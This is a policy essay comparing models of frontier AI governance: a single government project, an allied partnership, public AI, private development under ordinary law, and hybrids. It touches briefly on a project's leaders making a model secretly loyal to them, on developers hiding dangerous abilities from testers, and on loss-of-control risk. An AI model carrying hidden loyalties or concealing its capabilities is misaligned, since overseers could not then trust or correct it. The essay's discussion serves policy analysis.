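Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected Washington to take charge of AGI development by about 2027 or 2028 and thought it should. He argued that a start-up can't protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should control something so powerful when the government has a chain of command and two centuries of constitutional checks. He imagined the leading companies joining more or less voluntarily,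 in a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. His project could therefore be a hybrid in legal form, but there would be only one such project.

Hadshar and Davidson think that merging Western AGI development into one project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they call this very uncertain. A single project would have no rivals with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. It could also keep its best models to itself, because it wouldn't have to sell them to keep up with competitors. Its leaders could more easily make a model secretly loyal to them. The project would also work more closely with the White House, since there is only one president to deal with. Its founders could write in checks and balances but abandon them later, whereas a company can't choose to remove the check its competitors provide.

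The two other effects they consider could go either way:

- Racing: one project would end the race among Western companies. But China might respond by centralizing and speeding up, and American politicians might find it harder to pause a project whose purpose was to beat China.
- Security: one project would have fewer systems to defend and more money for guarding them. It would also be a more tempting target, and a very large one would have more staff and buildings through which a spy could get in.

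They say they could be wrong if the government cannot secure several developers or regulate the race between them, or if China lacks the chips to respond. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do, and accept that a higher risk could outweigh the danger of concentrated power. Aschenbrenner also worries about concentrated power, but he sees a chief executive as a greater danger than a president.

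They think that whether either plan is designed well matters more than the number of projects. Both designs they sketch are hybrids. In one, a central project only trains models and tests their safety, while private companies adapt its near-best models and sell access to them. In the other, several developers compete but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model, which is close to licensing.

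### A partnership with allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a public–private partnership led by the United States and open to allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. Belfield compares it with a private project and a national one on seven properties. He ranks the partnership first on five: legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding races and resisting misuse. He ranks the national project first on security and the private project first on feasibility, where the partnership ranks last.

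The members would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a cluster in the United States and train one frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would build larger clusters, then absorb other projects by giving the partnership priority for advanced chips. Belfield cites as a precedent the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds with allies that get more access the more they contribute. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

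The US government would make the final decisions. Its allies would have no votes, unlike in Forethought's version of Intelsat, but they could object or leave. A threat to leave would be serious because the partnership needs Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories. Like Cheng and Katzke, Belfield considers nationalization unlikely, and he thinks companies would cooperate more willingly in a partnership that let them profit.

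The rankings are Belfield's own judgements and don't show how large the gaps between them are. Part of his argument has also weakened since 2024. He thought cost-sharing would be attractive because a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars would mean "betting the company", but Anthropic alone has since reportedly made commitments on that scale. The Trump administration's temporary attempt to cut British testers off from unreleased models suggests that even close allies can't count on access.

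A separate Forethought note tentatively favors an international project over a US-only project, regulated private development or a project led by the United Nations. It suggests that a coalition might be able to slow down at the critical time and stop its leading member from becoming a dictatorship. The main risks it raises are bureaucracy, poor decisions and the same concentration of power that worries Hadshar and Davidson.

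### Public AI

Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to own data centres and train its own models, alongside private companies. They would also regulate those companies somewhat like utilities. Chip makers, cloud providers and model developers would have to stay separate and serve all customers on equal terms, and the law would limit foreign ownership.

Some advocates of state control argue that dependence on a few companies is a security risk, and cite Elon Musk's refusal to provide Starlink coverage for a Ukrainian attack. If a superintelligent model appeared, they would rather that public employees in a closed, classified facility handled it first than engineers whose employer wanted to launch it. They also cite the government's long experience of guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples. That experience is relevant, but the lapses at Los Alamos show that it does not guarantee security.

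Lockwood objects that an AI company could move to a country with lighter rules, whereas a utility can't leave its customers. In 2024 he also doubted that a major technology company would ever withhold a critical product over a political disagreement. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic two years later partly supports both Lockwood and the view he doubted, since the company refused the government's terms but offered to help it change suppliers. OpenAI reached a replacement deal faster than any public laboratory could have trained a substitute.

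The greater difficulty is scale. When Sitaraman and Pascal wrote, the Energy Department's AI initiative had a budget request of $455 million. They consider existing public programmes far too small, but Congress would have to spend about 200 times that request to match the planned investment at the Paducah campus alone. A public model for veterans' benefits or disease research would cost much less and might serve needs that companies neglect.

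### Private development under ordinary law

Sitaraman and Pascal also describe their opponents. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, prefers industry self-regulation, and Mark Zuckerberg has argued that breaking up American technology companies would let Chinese ones dominate. James Lewis, a security expert, saw no evidence that monopolies hamper American innovation and warned against experimenting with break-ups during a conflict with China. Adam Thierer, who argues against government control of AI, is also an opponent.

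These critics would still hold AI companies to contract, fraud, negligence and antitrust law, and courts would judge a company on evidence of what it had done. This would avoid giving officials the power to choose who may launch a product. The argument became stronger in 2026, when the White House approved OpenAI's customers one by one without publishing a standard.

Lawsuits work better for defective products than for catastrophes, where the damage could exceed what the company is worth. Victims may also be unable to prove which model helped an attacker.

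### Do hybrids slide toward one pole?

A hybrid may be only a stage on the way to full state or private control. British Steel was nationalized 15 months after the government stepped in, and Comsat's special status ended with its sale to a private company. Officials who find that they can't control a developer will ask for more power, while a developer that becomes indispensable can demand that they give up some of theirs.

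Hadshar and Davidson answer three arguments that development must end in a single project. One is that training will become too expensive for more than one developer. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and the market is worth $25 billion. Two companies splitting the market equally would each take in $12.5 billion and make a $2.5 billion profit, so both could survive. If the market were worth $15 billion, each would lose $2.5 billion and one would probably leave.

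Another argument is that AI able to improve itself could give the leading developer an unbeatable advantage. Proposed remedies include outside oversight, cheap public access to models close to the best, and a duty to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. Selling weights would also make them easier to steal unless every buyer guarded them properly. The third argument is that national security will force the government to centralize development, but defence contracts already let it take part without centralizing.

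Hybrids have a mixed historical record. The Bell System's regulated monopoly lasted about seventy years, and contractors have run Los Alamos for the government since 1943. But telephone technology changed slowly, and Los Alamos has had one main customer. Frontier AI developers have neither advantage, so these examples are only weak evidence that an AI hybrid would last.

### State power without public limits

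Civil libertarians also worry that a government can do through a company what the law forbids it to do directly. The US Constitution restrains the government but generally not private companies. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police usually need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged that its analysts had searched, without a warrant, location data bought from commercial brokers. An AI developer that analysed such data for an agency could extend the practice to many more people.

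Sitaraman and Parek say that outsourcing can prevent legal accountability, and they see related dangers in close fusion between state and company. In the United Arab Emirates, members of the royal families invest in AI projects and also head government agencies, so outsiders often can't tell how involved the state is.

American courts can sometimes intervene. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing a group for its views, and Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic partly because the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. But a company that gives in has no reason to sue, and the people affected by its decision may not be able to. In another 2024 case, social media users lost because they couldn't show that official pressure had caused the platforms to remove their posts.

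Full public ownership wouldn't necessarily protect people better than a hybrid. The National Security Agency was a public body under judicial and congressional oversight when it collected most Americans' telephone records. Sitaraman and Pascal concede that the government has abused its powers, and want strict privacy rules and independent oversight for public AI. A hybrid could meet the same standard if its founding law held developers acting for a government agency to that agency's own limits, and required officials to put their requests in writing.

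### Where the sides part

Much of the argument comes down to five questions of fact or judgement.

| Question | Position that gains from a "yes" | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Is a catastrophic accident fairly likely? | Licensing or a single project | Estimates vary widely, and none has happened |
| Can testers recognize a dangerous model before release? | Hybrids with a public veto | British testers have found real weaknesses, but there is no agreed test for loss of control |
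| Can the state hire and keep enough experts? | Public AI or a government project | Britain has done so for testing; the American testing centre is much smaller |
| Would China speed up if the West centralized? | Several competing developers | Only arguments about incentives |
| Do officials misuse discretionary power? | Private development under ordinary law | The California court found retaliation against Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit saw a contract dispute |

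Governments can learn more about testing and hiring fairly cheaply. They could give a well-funded institute several models, some with dangerous abilities that their developers had hidden, and count how many of those models it identified. China's reaction to Western centralization is much harder to study, because the West would have to centralize first and might not be able to undo it.
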